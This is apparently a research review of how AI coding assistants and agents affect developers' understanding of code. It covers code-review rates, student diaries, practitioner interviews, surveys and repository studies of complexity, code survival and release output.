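METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzes the same data and estimates a speedup of 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and developers considered. An analysis of transcripts of seven METR staff members' work with Claude Code, published in February (METR, 2026), suggested that AI made the tasks they used it for 1.5 to 13 times faster. Its author calls this a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity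 gain was substantially lower.

Developers may have been reluctant to work without AI because they had lost some of the knowledge they needed to do so. They may equally have disliked spending 20 hours on something an agent could finish in two, as one participant put it. METR did not test their understanding, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Some participants also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed when they used AI, so two tasks that took equally long could leave the next developer with very different amounts of work.

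## How much of the AI-written code developers read

The amount of code developers read limits how much of it they can understand. Some researchers have measured this reading by recording developers' screens while they worked with AI. Others have used records of code review, in which a colleague can read what the author skipped.

### Watching developers work

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and brain activity of 11 students with programming experience while they were "vibe coding", which means describing what a program should do and leaving the code to AI. Each student spent one 20-minute session on their own project and another on an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf tournaments. They used a chat assistant, GitHub Copilot Chat, for one project and the agent in the code editor Cursor for the other. The researchers randomly chose which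 tool each student used on which project.

The researchers divided the 22 sessions into cycles, each running from one prompt to the next, and noted what students looked at to check the AI's work.

| Cycles in which students read code | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own project | 73% | 29% |
| Unfamiliar project | 62% | 34% |

The difference between the tools is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Students using the agent more often checked the running application instead, in 83% of cycles compared with 47% for the chat assistant. Their most common pattern, in 28% of cycles, was to go from the prompt to the application without reading the code or the agent's output.

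These figures don't show what share of the AI's code went unread. "Reading code" included reading code the students had written themselves, and people who apply a chat assistant's changes by hand have to open the files anyway. The researchers counted looking at a diff, a display of the changed lines, as reading the AI's output and not as reading code, so some agent users saw new code in cycles that don't count toward the 29%. But students asked the agent for larger changes, so each cycle in which they didn't read code could leave more of it unread.

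Schutz and colleagues did not test what the students understood. In the web game experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who reviewed an agent's edits less carefully knew less about their code, which suggests that skipping the reading reduces understanding.

The researchers also used brain recordings to study students' motivation and mental load. They estimated motivation from the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain. This measure stayed near neutral with the agent but leaned toward engagement when students used the chat assistant on their own projects. Mental load, measured separately, was higher with the agent on both kinds of project, especially while students wrote prompts and checked the application.

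This part of the evidence is weak. The headset failed in two sessions, leaving recordings of only three students using an agent on their own projects, and the researchers did not test the differences statistically. If the result holds up, agent users worked hard, but their effort went into describing and checking the program's behavior.

A smaller study, *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026), observed four engineers at a software company in the Philippines as they used an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four paid attention while the agent was planning. Once it began filling the screen with code, two of them looked around the room, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterward, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarize the first one. A sample of four can only illustrate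 the problem, and the number of functions is easy to look up. The more informative finding is that the engineers stopped because the script had produced the right file and they considered the job done.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Reviewers might still read code that its authors haven't read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

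The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

The company handled this mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a person wrote at least one review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 1,000 pull requests the company had before, these shares give roughly the following numbers.

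| What people did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| Approved without a comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| Did not review | 110 | 990 |
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

People at the company therefore reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no colleague reviewed grew ninefold. Staff may have read more code in total than before while knowing a smaller share of the program.

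A reviewer who approves a 60-line change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. One would expect this if people had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the rest without reading it carefully.

Reviewers don't seem to have given AI-written changes less attention. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, people were about as likely to review AI-written changes as others. They wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written changes and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Human review became less common across the company's code as a whole because there was so much more code.

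### What a steady revert rate shows

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it caused a problem. The share of reverts fell slightly, though it should have risen if weaker review had let many more broken changes through. Authors also didn't have to follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes within the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against slower damage, because these measures miss many defects and failures in running systems. The share of reverts can also stay low because the number of other changes is growing so fast.

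The revert rate is a much weaker measure of understanding. Suppose an agent adds a rule for school groups to the theater's ticket program, and Ana merges it without reading it. If the rule works, nobody reverts it, whether or not anyone understands it. The missing knowledge causes trouble only when the theater wants to change the rule and nobody knows which other prices depend on it. A developer can also revert a change without knowing why it failed.

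Developers who don't understand a program are more likely to make bad changes to it, and some of those changes are later reverted. The steady revert rate is therefore weak evidence that poor understanding had not yet done great damage at this company. Developers' output was also still growing at the end of the study, which would be unlikely if the team had become stuck. But the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of the code was less than six months old when the data ended. Agents may also have done enough of the later work that the developers' lack of knowledge did not slow them down.

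### Is this happening elsewhere?

The company is unusual because it has unlimited AI budgets and an explicit target for pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 across 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other large organizations. In both periods, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

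The rate of commenting changed much more. Reviewers wrote only 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure for other pull requests was 46%, though some of these probably involved AI that the researchers could not detect. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different groups of contributors, but it fits the company's experience.

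Human review was rarest for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which are usually run by software. At the lowest point, people reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, down from about half in early 2024. The researchers defined this group by volume, so not all of its code came from AI.

Open-source projects may also give the least review to the contributors who most need it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For changes written without AI, the pattern was reversed. The AI-assisted changes from contributors who owned little code may have been smaller or safer, but these contributors are also the least likely to notice that an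 agent has misunderstood the program.

The most widely quoted figure comes from Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged without review by either a person or an AI were 31.3% more common in the quarters of highest use. Faros sells a platform for monitoring and governing AI coding, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so it benefits if managers worry about unreviewed code.

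That is a relative increase, not the share of code that goes unreviewed. A team that used to merge 10 unreviewed changes a month would now merge about 13. Developers also merged 16.2% more pull requests, so if the figure counts pull requests, around half of the increase could come from higher output alone. The comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at these companies over the same period. It also counts AI reviews as reviews, so it would miss much of what happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

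Faros also reports 57.9% more monthly incidents in the periods of high AI use. The same doubts apply to this figure, but it illustrates how failures can increase while the revert rate stays steady.

### What reviewers used to learn

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and sorted hundreds of review comments by topic. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected. Reviews also spread knowledge, kept people aware of what colleagues were doing, and produced alternative solutions. Understanding the change was central to reviewing it. A reviewer who finds no bugs may therefore still have done something useful by learning how the new code works.

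A reviewer can pass this knowledge on to people outside the original review. Suppose Ben reviews Ana's change to the price rules, then reviews Cara's change to the refunds and tells her that it conflicts with Ana's new rule. Cara now knows something about code she has never opened. If Ben had reviewed Cara's change first, he could not have told her about the conflict.

*The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (Dorner and Mendez, 2025) simulated how information could spread along such chains, using four weeks of real reviews at several companies and open-source projects. At Spotify, half of the participants could have reached at least 72% of the network, and the best-placed person could have reached 85%. At Microsoft, one person's information could have reached up to 26,216 people. These are upper limits because the simulation assumes that everyone takes in everything and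 passes it on at every opportunity. *Measuring Information Diffusion in Code Review at Spotify* (2024) describes these conditions as unlikely in practice. The simulation shows that code review connects people well enough to spread knowledge widely, but it doesn't measure how much they learn.

If an AI reviews Ana's change in Ben's place, Ben doesn't learn about the new rule, so he can't warn Cara or repair the rule while Ana is on vacation. The AI may still find more bugs than Ben would have, and its comments may teach Ana something. If an agent also wrote the change and Ana didn't read it, the number of people who know how it works falls from two to zero.

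The team also loses the chance for Ben to notice that a change would spoil the design, as the original programmers noticed in Naur's compiler story. An AI reviewer may miss the problem if nobody wrote down the reasons for the design. Dorner and Mendez predict that AI review will weaken accountability and trust as well as understanding, because an AI can't answer for a change it has approved. They did not test this prediction.

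AI can help developers read code without replacing them as readers. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. A summary that directs a reviewer to the ten lines that matter in a 400-line change could teach them more than skimming the whole change. It could also make them confident enough to approve the change without opening it.

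## What developers and students report

Review records show how often people approved changes without comment, but researchers have to ask those people why they did so and how they coped when they later had to work on the code. Diaries, interviews, blog posts and surveys can show how comprehension debt builds up. They are much weaker evidence of how common it is, because participants usually volunteer and nobody tests what they understand.

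### Eight weeks of student diaries

*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analyzed 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in teams of four to six for eight weeks, building an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting. They could use any AI tools, and mostly mentioned chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The diaries didn't count toward grades, so the students had less reason to present themselves well.

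Ahmad identified four patterns that added to the debt. The most direct was accepting code as a black box. Students would paste a whole layout file into ChatGPT, describe how the screen should look, and use the file it returned. This caused problems when the code had to change. One student who wanted to edit it found even the simplest syntax of the language hard to understand.

Context mismatch arose when the assistant didn't have access to the rest of the project. For example, one student had to correct database queries because ChatGPT had written them without information about the team's database setup. Ahmad counts this as adding to the debt because students often lacked the knowledge to adapt such code. But adapting it could also teach them something, since repairing a query requires looking at the database. One student found that Google's Gemini, which had access to the project through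 the programming tool, gave better-informed feedback. Coding agents that search the whole repository should make context mismatch less common, but they also remove one reason to look at the code.

Ahmad calls another pattern dependency-induced atrophy. Students who kept relying on AI put less effort into reading documentation and working through errors themselves. One student used ChatGPT to get started with React Native, a framework for building phone apps, and wrote that ChatGPT had become a "crutch".

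The fourth pattern was skipped verification. Some students committed code that seemed to work and found its errors only when the app ran. The diaries are least informative about this pattern because students could not write about an error they had missed until it caused trouble. Most of the students Ahmad quotes on it had noticed that the AI was wrong. One received a long, useless solution and solved the problem with teammates instead.

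Ahmad argues that these patterns reinforce each other because students who rely heavily on AI learn less and are then less able to check its work. Telling them to verify the output doesn't help much if they lack the knowledge to do it.

Other students reduced the debt by using AI to explain things. One rewrote AI-generated code and made sure to understand it before using it. Others asked about errors in their own code or learned about built-in functions. The experiment by Shen and Tamkin gives this pattern some support beyond the diaries, since the few people who asked for explanations scored much better than those who had AI write everything.

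Ahmad doesn't report how many students showed each pattern. The course also ended after eight weeks, so the diaries can't show what happens when someone returns to the code a year later.

### Putting off understanding on purpose

Some professional developers described a more deliberate choice. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations who build AI agents for software engineering. Fifteen worked at large technology companies, and 18 used such agents in their daily work.

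Interviewees describe the debt building up when an agent produces more code than colleagues can review and the team moves on because the code works. One said that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contained 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them. The problem shows up when somebody wants to reorganize the code and, as another interviewee put it, has "no way to begin". A third knew there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code but felt they had no choice but to keep going.

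These developers knew they were postponing the work of understanding the code, although they couldn't know how much work it would be. Their experience doesn't fit Osmani's view that comprehension debt builds up unnoticed.

The way agents wrote code added to that work. One interviewee complained that agents added more conditions to very long functions instead of reorganizing them. Another found the same 1,000 lines in two places, with the old version still there, so readers had to understand both. Some of the knowledge developers needed had never been in the code. One interviewee would ask a colleague why something was written a certain way, and pointed out that the model had no way to do this.

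### What "53.9% effective" means

When a bug appeared in code that nobody understood, some of these developers had an AI agent find and fix it, then ran regression tests, which check that existing features still work. Lyu and colleagues label this practice "53.9% Effective".

The 53.9% figure appears to be the share of survey respondents who gave a favorable rating, not the share of bugs that AI fixed. It comes from a follow-up survey in which 80 people who had built such agents rated practices from 1 (very ineffective) to 5 (essential). The researchers recruited 55 of the 80 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded applicants who couldn't describe an agent they had built.

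It is also unclear what respondents thought the practice was effective at. Suppose an agent repairs the refund rules in the theater's ticket program and all the tests pass. Ana might call this effective because customers get the right refunds, while Ben might disagree because nobody on the team understands the rules any better. Lyu and colleagues write that the practice bypasses the debt instead of repaying it.

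The agent builders surveyed gave returning maintenance to AI the lowest rating of the 12 practices, though they might be expected to favor it. Regeneration, in which AI writes the code again from specifications and tests, received 67.1%. The highest rating, 83.8%, went to turning recurring project knowledge into written instructions that agents can reuse.

### What practitioners write about

Tavantzis and colleagues drew on a wider range of experience by reviewing articles and blog posts. They searched Google and individual platforms for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding" combined with terms for AI coding. They also followed references, used an AI model to look for more sources, and added articles they already knew. They screened the resulting 135 candidates for relevance, scored those that remained on criteria such as expertise, evidence and objectivity, and kept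 76, including 11 from companies or vendors.

The writers blamed several things besides the speed of AI. Developers accept code without questioning it, partly because it looks polished. Reviews become shallower as the volume of code grows, and nobody records the reasons for decisions. Deadlines encourage people to accept code rather than spend time understanding it. Existing technical debt makes the problem worse, because unnecessary complexity is harder to recognize once it is in the program.

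They also described signs of comprehension debt that a developer can notice. Adding features feels easy, but debugging a six-month-old function is strangely hard. Developers paste error messages into a chat without first guessing at the cause, struggle to sketch the system on a whiteboard, or avoid parts of it they no longer trust. None of these signs is conclusive. A developer might avoid a module because its code is bad, and an experienced one might paste in an error message to save time.

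Writers reported other problems besides slow repairs. Some feared that teams couldn't respond to a security incident in a system they didn't understand. Others described anxiety, skill loss, or needing a subscription for work they used to do with a text editor. New employees took longer to settle in because colleagues couldn't explain the code to them. Reviewers could no longer assume that the person submitting a change understood it.

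Many of the same writers recommend AI as part of the remedy. It can explain unfamiliar code, make a video walkthrough or argue against its own solution. One suggested setup has an agent quiz developers about a change and block the commit until they can explain it. But another writer warns that an AI asked why a decision was made may invent a convincing reason, so its explanations are safer for learning how code works than for learning why it was written that way.

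These 76 sources don't show that most developers have this problem. The reviewers searched for discussions of missing understanding, so their results would rarely include a developer who had used agents for a year without difficulty. People with a problem are also more likely to write about it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 developers have lost track of their own programs and 5% of them write about it, while 0.5% of the other 900 write about not having the problem. About half of the articles would then describe the problem, even though only a tenth of developers have it.

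The articles are also not fully independent of each other. Many respond to the first blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review and whose posts are among its sources. The reviewers tried to limit this influence by leaving out articles that only restated Storey's position, and they deliberately didn't report how many sources mentioned each theme.

### Losing track of a system without losing skill

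The practitioners' list of consequences combines missing knowledge of a system with fading programming skill. A 90-minute group discussion with 22 participants at a software design conference in Germany in July 2026 treated the two separately. van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls (2026), who moderated it, describe skill degradation in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* as losing an ability one used to have. They describe cognitive debt as accepting that one doesn't fully understand parts of a system one is responsible for, and say that over time this weakens the organization's ability to solve problems.

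At the theater, Ana could keep all her programming skills and still be unable to explain the six files she merged without reading. Ben could know every rule in the program but have become slow at writing code without AI. If both leave, they take their skills to their next jobs, and the theater is left with a program that nobody there understands.

van Heesch and colleagues suggest three ways in which the debt grows. People accept decisions that look plausible and seem unlikely to do much harm. When they do think about a decision, they do so too briefly to remember it. And if an agent asks for approval very often, they start clicking yes automatically, as many people do with cookie banners. These explanations are the researchers' own interpretation, developed from a remark by the participant who introduced the term.

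One participant objected that an architect doesn't need to know how a component works inside if it is well contained and its behavior can be measured from outside. This fits a definition of the debt based on what people need to know. The architect can do without that knowledge as long as the component stays contained, but somebody still has to understand it well enough to repair it. The group broadly agreed that people should put more effort into understanding code where a mistake would be more serious. Oertel and colleagues report that 11 of the 33 people interviewed in the Rostock experiment likewise said they were more comfortable giving AI tasks that were less critical, simpler or easy to check. Seven avoided AI coding tools for hobby projects or when they wanted to learn something.

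The researchers call their work an experience report, not a formal study. Eighteen participants filled in a questionnaire, and 12 of them held academic positions. Nine used AI tools only weekly or occasionally, so they may have had little experience of approving an agent's requests all day. The distinction between losing skill and losing knowledge of a system is still useful, because it doesn't depend on how many participants had experienced either loss.

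### Why survey percentages are hard to interpret

Surveys can reach people who would never write a blog post, but their results depend heavily on the questions asked. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, recruited through social media and professional networks. Seventy-three percent agreed that AI-assisted development may harm collaboration, learning or skill growth.

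This result is weaker than it sounds, because someone could agree with the statement while worrying only that colleagues will talk less, or while considering the harm possible but never having seen it. All ten of the survey's statements about risks were also worded negatively, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised all the figures.

Respondents also seemed to think better of their own habits than of other people's. Nearly 90% said they regularly verified AI-generated code, but 63.5% agreed that developers may rely on such code without proper testing. Both can be true, since verifying code may mean only glancing through it. But people may also be reluctant to admit skipping checks, even in an anonymous survey.

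Jahan and colleagues then interviewed 20 of the respondents, and 16 reported difficulty recovering the reasons behind AI-generated code. The interviewers had asked participants whether they could remember a time when they or another developer had to change such code without knowing those reasons. One case was enough for a yes, so the result shows that most participants knew of the problem, but not how often it occurs. Seven of the 16 blamed missing comments or documentation, which Storey would call intent debt.

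The individual accounts are more useful for understanding what goes wrong. One developer generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of review, still hadn't looked at every file. Another had trouble changing and debugging code they had accepted without fully understanding. Of the 118 survey respondents who gave a usable example of AI improving their software, 25 mentioned help with understanding code.

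A survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes for the company Undo reached a similar conclusion. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), it found that coding agents had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo's CTO isn't worried* (Deslandes, 2026) explains that Undo sells debugging tools that record a program as it runs so that engineers can replay what happened. The company therefore benefits if managers see debugging as their main problem. The conclusion may still be right, but the survey adds little independent evidence.

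### Can people judge their own understanding?

Self-reports would still be informative if people knew what they didn't understand. In two of the experiments, people's self-ratings roughly matched their test results, but they were rating small pieces of code they had just produced. Developers who look back over months of work have a harder task, and Krüger and Hebig's interviews suggest that their first answers may overstate how much they understand.

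General opinions about AI are less reliable than ratings of particular code. In the Rostock study, every participant said in interviews that they usually understand generated code less well, but most had not rated their own generated solution lower. The tasks may have been too small to make a difference, as three participants suggested. But the researchers asked the general question only after revealing what the study was about, which could have encouraged people to agree.

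Developers also can't easily judge whether AI has reduced their understanding, because they have to imagine how well they would know the program if they had written it by hand. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged a similar comparison when they estimated how much time AI was saving them. A developer who says "I can't explain this function" can check this by trying. A manager who wants to find comprehension debt would therefore learn more by asking developers which files they couldn't explain than by asking whether AI has made them understand less.

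## What happens to repositories after AI tools arrive

Researchers can use repository histories to compare thousands of projects before and after AI tools arrived, without relying on what developers notice and are willing to admit in self-reports. If comprehension debt slows later work, some of the slowdown should appear in these histories.

### What a version history shows

Each commit records which lines somebody changed, when, and under what name. Researchers use this history to estimate how much maintenance code needs. They measure how soon later commits change or delete new lines (churn) and how long lines stay untouched (survival). They sort later commits by purpose, since a bug fix, unlike a new feature, suggests a problem with the earlier code. They also run static analysis tools on old versions of a program to see how the program's complexity and the number of warnings have grown.

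Repository history doesn't record working time. If Ana spends four hours finding out why the theater's refund rule fails and then corrects one line, the history contains the same one-line commit as if she had known the answer at once. Code also looks stable when people avoid changing it because nobody understands it. AI use is visible only when it leaves a trace, such as a configuration file or a tool's name in the commit.

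### Before and after Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used configuration files to find 806 open-source repositories that had adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched these with 1,380 repositories that had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity but did not adopt Cursor during the study.

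Programs tend to grow and collect warnings even without AI tools, so looking only at the adopters would be misleading. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in repositories that adopted the tools with the change in those that had not. The following example uses invented figures.

| Average number of warnings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories that adopted Cursor | 200 | 312 | +56% |
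| Matched repositories | 150 | 180 | +20% |

If the adopters had followed the same trend as the matched group, their warnings would have risen by 20%, from 200 to 240. They actually had 312 warnings, which is 30% more than 240, so Cursor is estimated to have increased warnings by 30%.

This is correct only if both groups would have developed alike without Cursor, which nobody can check directly. The assumption is plausible because He and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' trends in the months before adoption. But a team might install Cursor because it is about to build something large, in which case its program would have grown more complex with any tool.

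After repositories adopted AI tools, static analysis warnings rose by 30.3% on average and cognitive complexity by 41.6%. Cognitive complexity, unlike cyclomatic complexity, is meant to reflect how hard code is for a person to follow. Both increases lasted. Adopters also added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain in speed was gone after two months.

The warnings and the complexity score are totals for the whole program, so they usually rise when a project adds code. In a second model that tracked each program's growth more closely, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to have come from the added code, while some of the added complexity came from how the code was written.

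### Does complexity slow a project down?

The second model also estimated how complexity affects the number of lines a project adds in the following month. Leaving out the other factors, the relationship is

change in ln(lines added) = 1.044 − 0.718 × change in ln(complexity).

Using Cursor by itself multiplies output by e^1.044, or about 2.8. That gain disappears once complexity grows to e^(1.044/0.718), or about 4.3, times its original level, or once warnings grow to about 5.9 times theirs. He et al. describe these as increases of roughly three and five times, not counting the original level.

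The measured rise in complexity was far smaller, at 41.6%. By this formula, that reduces output by about 22%, so most of the gain should have remained. The paper states that a doubling of complexity cuts output by 64.5%, although the figure implied by its coefficient is about 39%. Even the larger figure would leave a substantial gain.

Complexity therefore can't explain why the extra speed vanished within two months, and He and colleagues agree that it is probably not the only cause. They suggest that many developers were excited about Cursor at first, then became frustrated and stopped using it. Projects were still faster in months when somebody edited their Cursor configuration, a sign that the team was still using the tool. Losing track of the code may have been one of the frustrations, but the data don't cover this.

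### The same comparison with later agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied almost the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. Most of the projects adopted these agents in the spring and summer of 2025. The researchers separated projects with earlier signs of an AI code editor from those without.

| Average change after adopting agents | Agents came first (401 projects) | AI editor came first (117 projects) |
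|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Static analysis warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted agents as their first AI tool were still adding lines faster six months later, even though their complexity had risen by about a third. Complexity rose by a similar amount in projects that already used an AI editor, but they gained almost no speed. This is further evidence that added complexity doesn't quickly cancel the gain in speed. The projects with an AI editor may already have had most of the speed that AI could give them. They also had larger communities, where merging changes can take more coordination.

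The results for the second group are less reliable because it had only 73 comparison projects and its complexity was already unusually high two months before agents arrived. Agents therefore can't have caused the whole difference.

Teams also set up their agents differently. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links committing AI configuration files to the repository with a smaller drop in quality after teams adopt agents. Teams that write these files may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of this link.

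### Problems in AI-authored commits

Figures for a whole repository don't show which problems came from AI. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined individual commits, 302,600 of them in 6,299 repositories. In each, the account, author name, email address or co-author line identified an AI tool.

For each commit, the researchers ran static analysis on the before and after versions of the changed files. They attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for the same problem in the latest version of the program, matching it by the surrounding code because line numbers shift.

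The AI-authored commits introduced 484,366 problems. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it, such as an unused variable. Another 6.0% were likely bugs, and 4.7% were security problems. All the problems came from 9.1% of the commits, which introduced an average of 17.5 each. AI-authored commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

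In the latest version, 22.7% of the problems the researchers could track were still there. The researchers chose not to compare this with a human baseline because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so supposedly human commits would include AI-written code. Without a baseline, it is impossible to tell whether 22.7% is high.

Older problems were about as likely to remain as newer ones. Of those less than three months old, 21.3% remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers had been steadily working through the problems, fewer of the older ones should have been left. Most of the problems that disappeared may have done so soon after they arrived, and not always because somebody fixed them. The researchers counted a problem as resolved if its file had been deleted or rewritten. They also searched branches, separate copies of a program that developers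 work on before merging, so some problems may never have reached the main version. A manual check of 99 cases found that about 15% of the survival results were wrong.

A problem's survival also doesn't show how much it matters. An unused variable might slow a reader down by a few seconds, but Liu and colleagues found an undefined variable that stayed in a popular project for 42 days and caused an error whenever the program reached that line. Nor do people necessarily understand the code better when a problem disappears. If an agent rewrites the theater's refund module, the rewrite may remove 40 warnings but also make what Ana had learned about the old version less useful.

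### How long lines last

Other researchers have compared agent-written code with human code, although the code they classed as human may include unmarked AI work. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. Later commits changed or removed both kinds at similar rates overall, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for the agents' lines.

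The maintenance burden of agent code was also about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. Poorer understanding may be part of the reason, because fewer people read unreviewed code. But reviewers also catch bugs before the code is merged, and projects that skip review may test less.

The higher rate of corrective changes is in dispute. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analyzed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories in 88 ways to test how much the results depended on the method. They had AI models classify later commits by purpose and corrected for the models' errors. By this measure, about 24% of commits fixed a defect, whether they changed agent code or human code.

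Commits are difficult to classify. For example, a simple keyword rule counted one commit as a bug fix because its message began with "fix", but the commit mainly changed the style of 128 lines so that an automatic check would pass. Xia and Miller used better rules, with an AI model for unclear cases, and their classifications agreed closely with hand labels in a sample of 100 commits. Their finding may therefore be right for the projects they studied, but it isn't settled for agent code in general.

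The same commit also shows how a survival result can mislead. Devin, an agent that developers hand whole tasks, had written all 128 lines. If every line counts as independent evidence, one change of style looks like 128 separate cases of Devin's code not lasting. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's lines changed sooner than human ones when they treated lines as independent, but only three did once they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

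For agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, 24 of 44 analyses found that the agents' lines lasted longer than human lines, and one found the opposite. This agrees with *Will It Survive?* (2026), the team's earlier study of the same code, which found no support for the idea that agent code is disposable, meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon replace it. With each pull request weighted equally, later commits had changed 28.0% of agents' lines and 34.5% of human lines by the end of 2025.

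Code may survive for a long time because it works and nobody needs to change it, or because developers want to change it but are afraid to. The steady revert rate at the company that doubled its output is ambiguous in the same way.

### Who repairs agent-written code

In the repositories that Rahman and colleagues studied, people made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agent-written code. Agents made the other 12.3%, compared with 3.1% of the commits that changed human-written code. An agent that changed agent-written code was nearly always the same tool that had written it. People would have less need to understand agent-written code if agents maintained it themselves.

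Rahman and colleagues discuss a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues that seems to contradict this. It found that the agent that opened a pull request also made 69.6% of the fixes that followed within 30 days. Rahman and colleagues counted all later changes, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted only confirmed fixes soon after the merge. Some early changes are also part of the original job. In a sample of 20 commits in which Devin changed its own code, 14 continued the original task or did the next one in a series.

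The human share is probably an overestimate, because people can commit an agent's work under their own names. It falls to 83.7% if commits that list an AI tool as co-author are counted as the agent's. The agents' pull requests date from before August 2025, and the researchers followed the code only until the end of that year, so newer agents may do more of the maintenance.

Still, developers could not leave most of the upkeep to agents during this period. Somebody had to understand the code well enough to change it, or at least to tell an AI tool what to change. The commit counts don't show whether this was the person who had merged the code or a colleague.

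### More code, slightly more software

A repository can become more active without producing more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It compared each new AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

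| Output | Autocompletion | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Autonomous agents added commits equal to another 34% of a developer's earlier output. Adding the estimates for all three kinds of tool gives the study's main result, an increase of about 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The estimates come from different groups of developers, so the researchers didn't observe these total increases in any one group.

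Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still have to do. Suppose, hypothetically, that a release takes 100 hours, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, a release takes 73 hours, and the team can make 37% more releases in the same time. The gain would be smaller if reviewers had more code to read.

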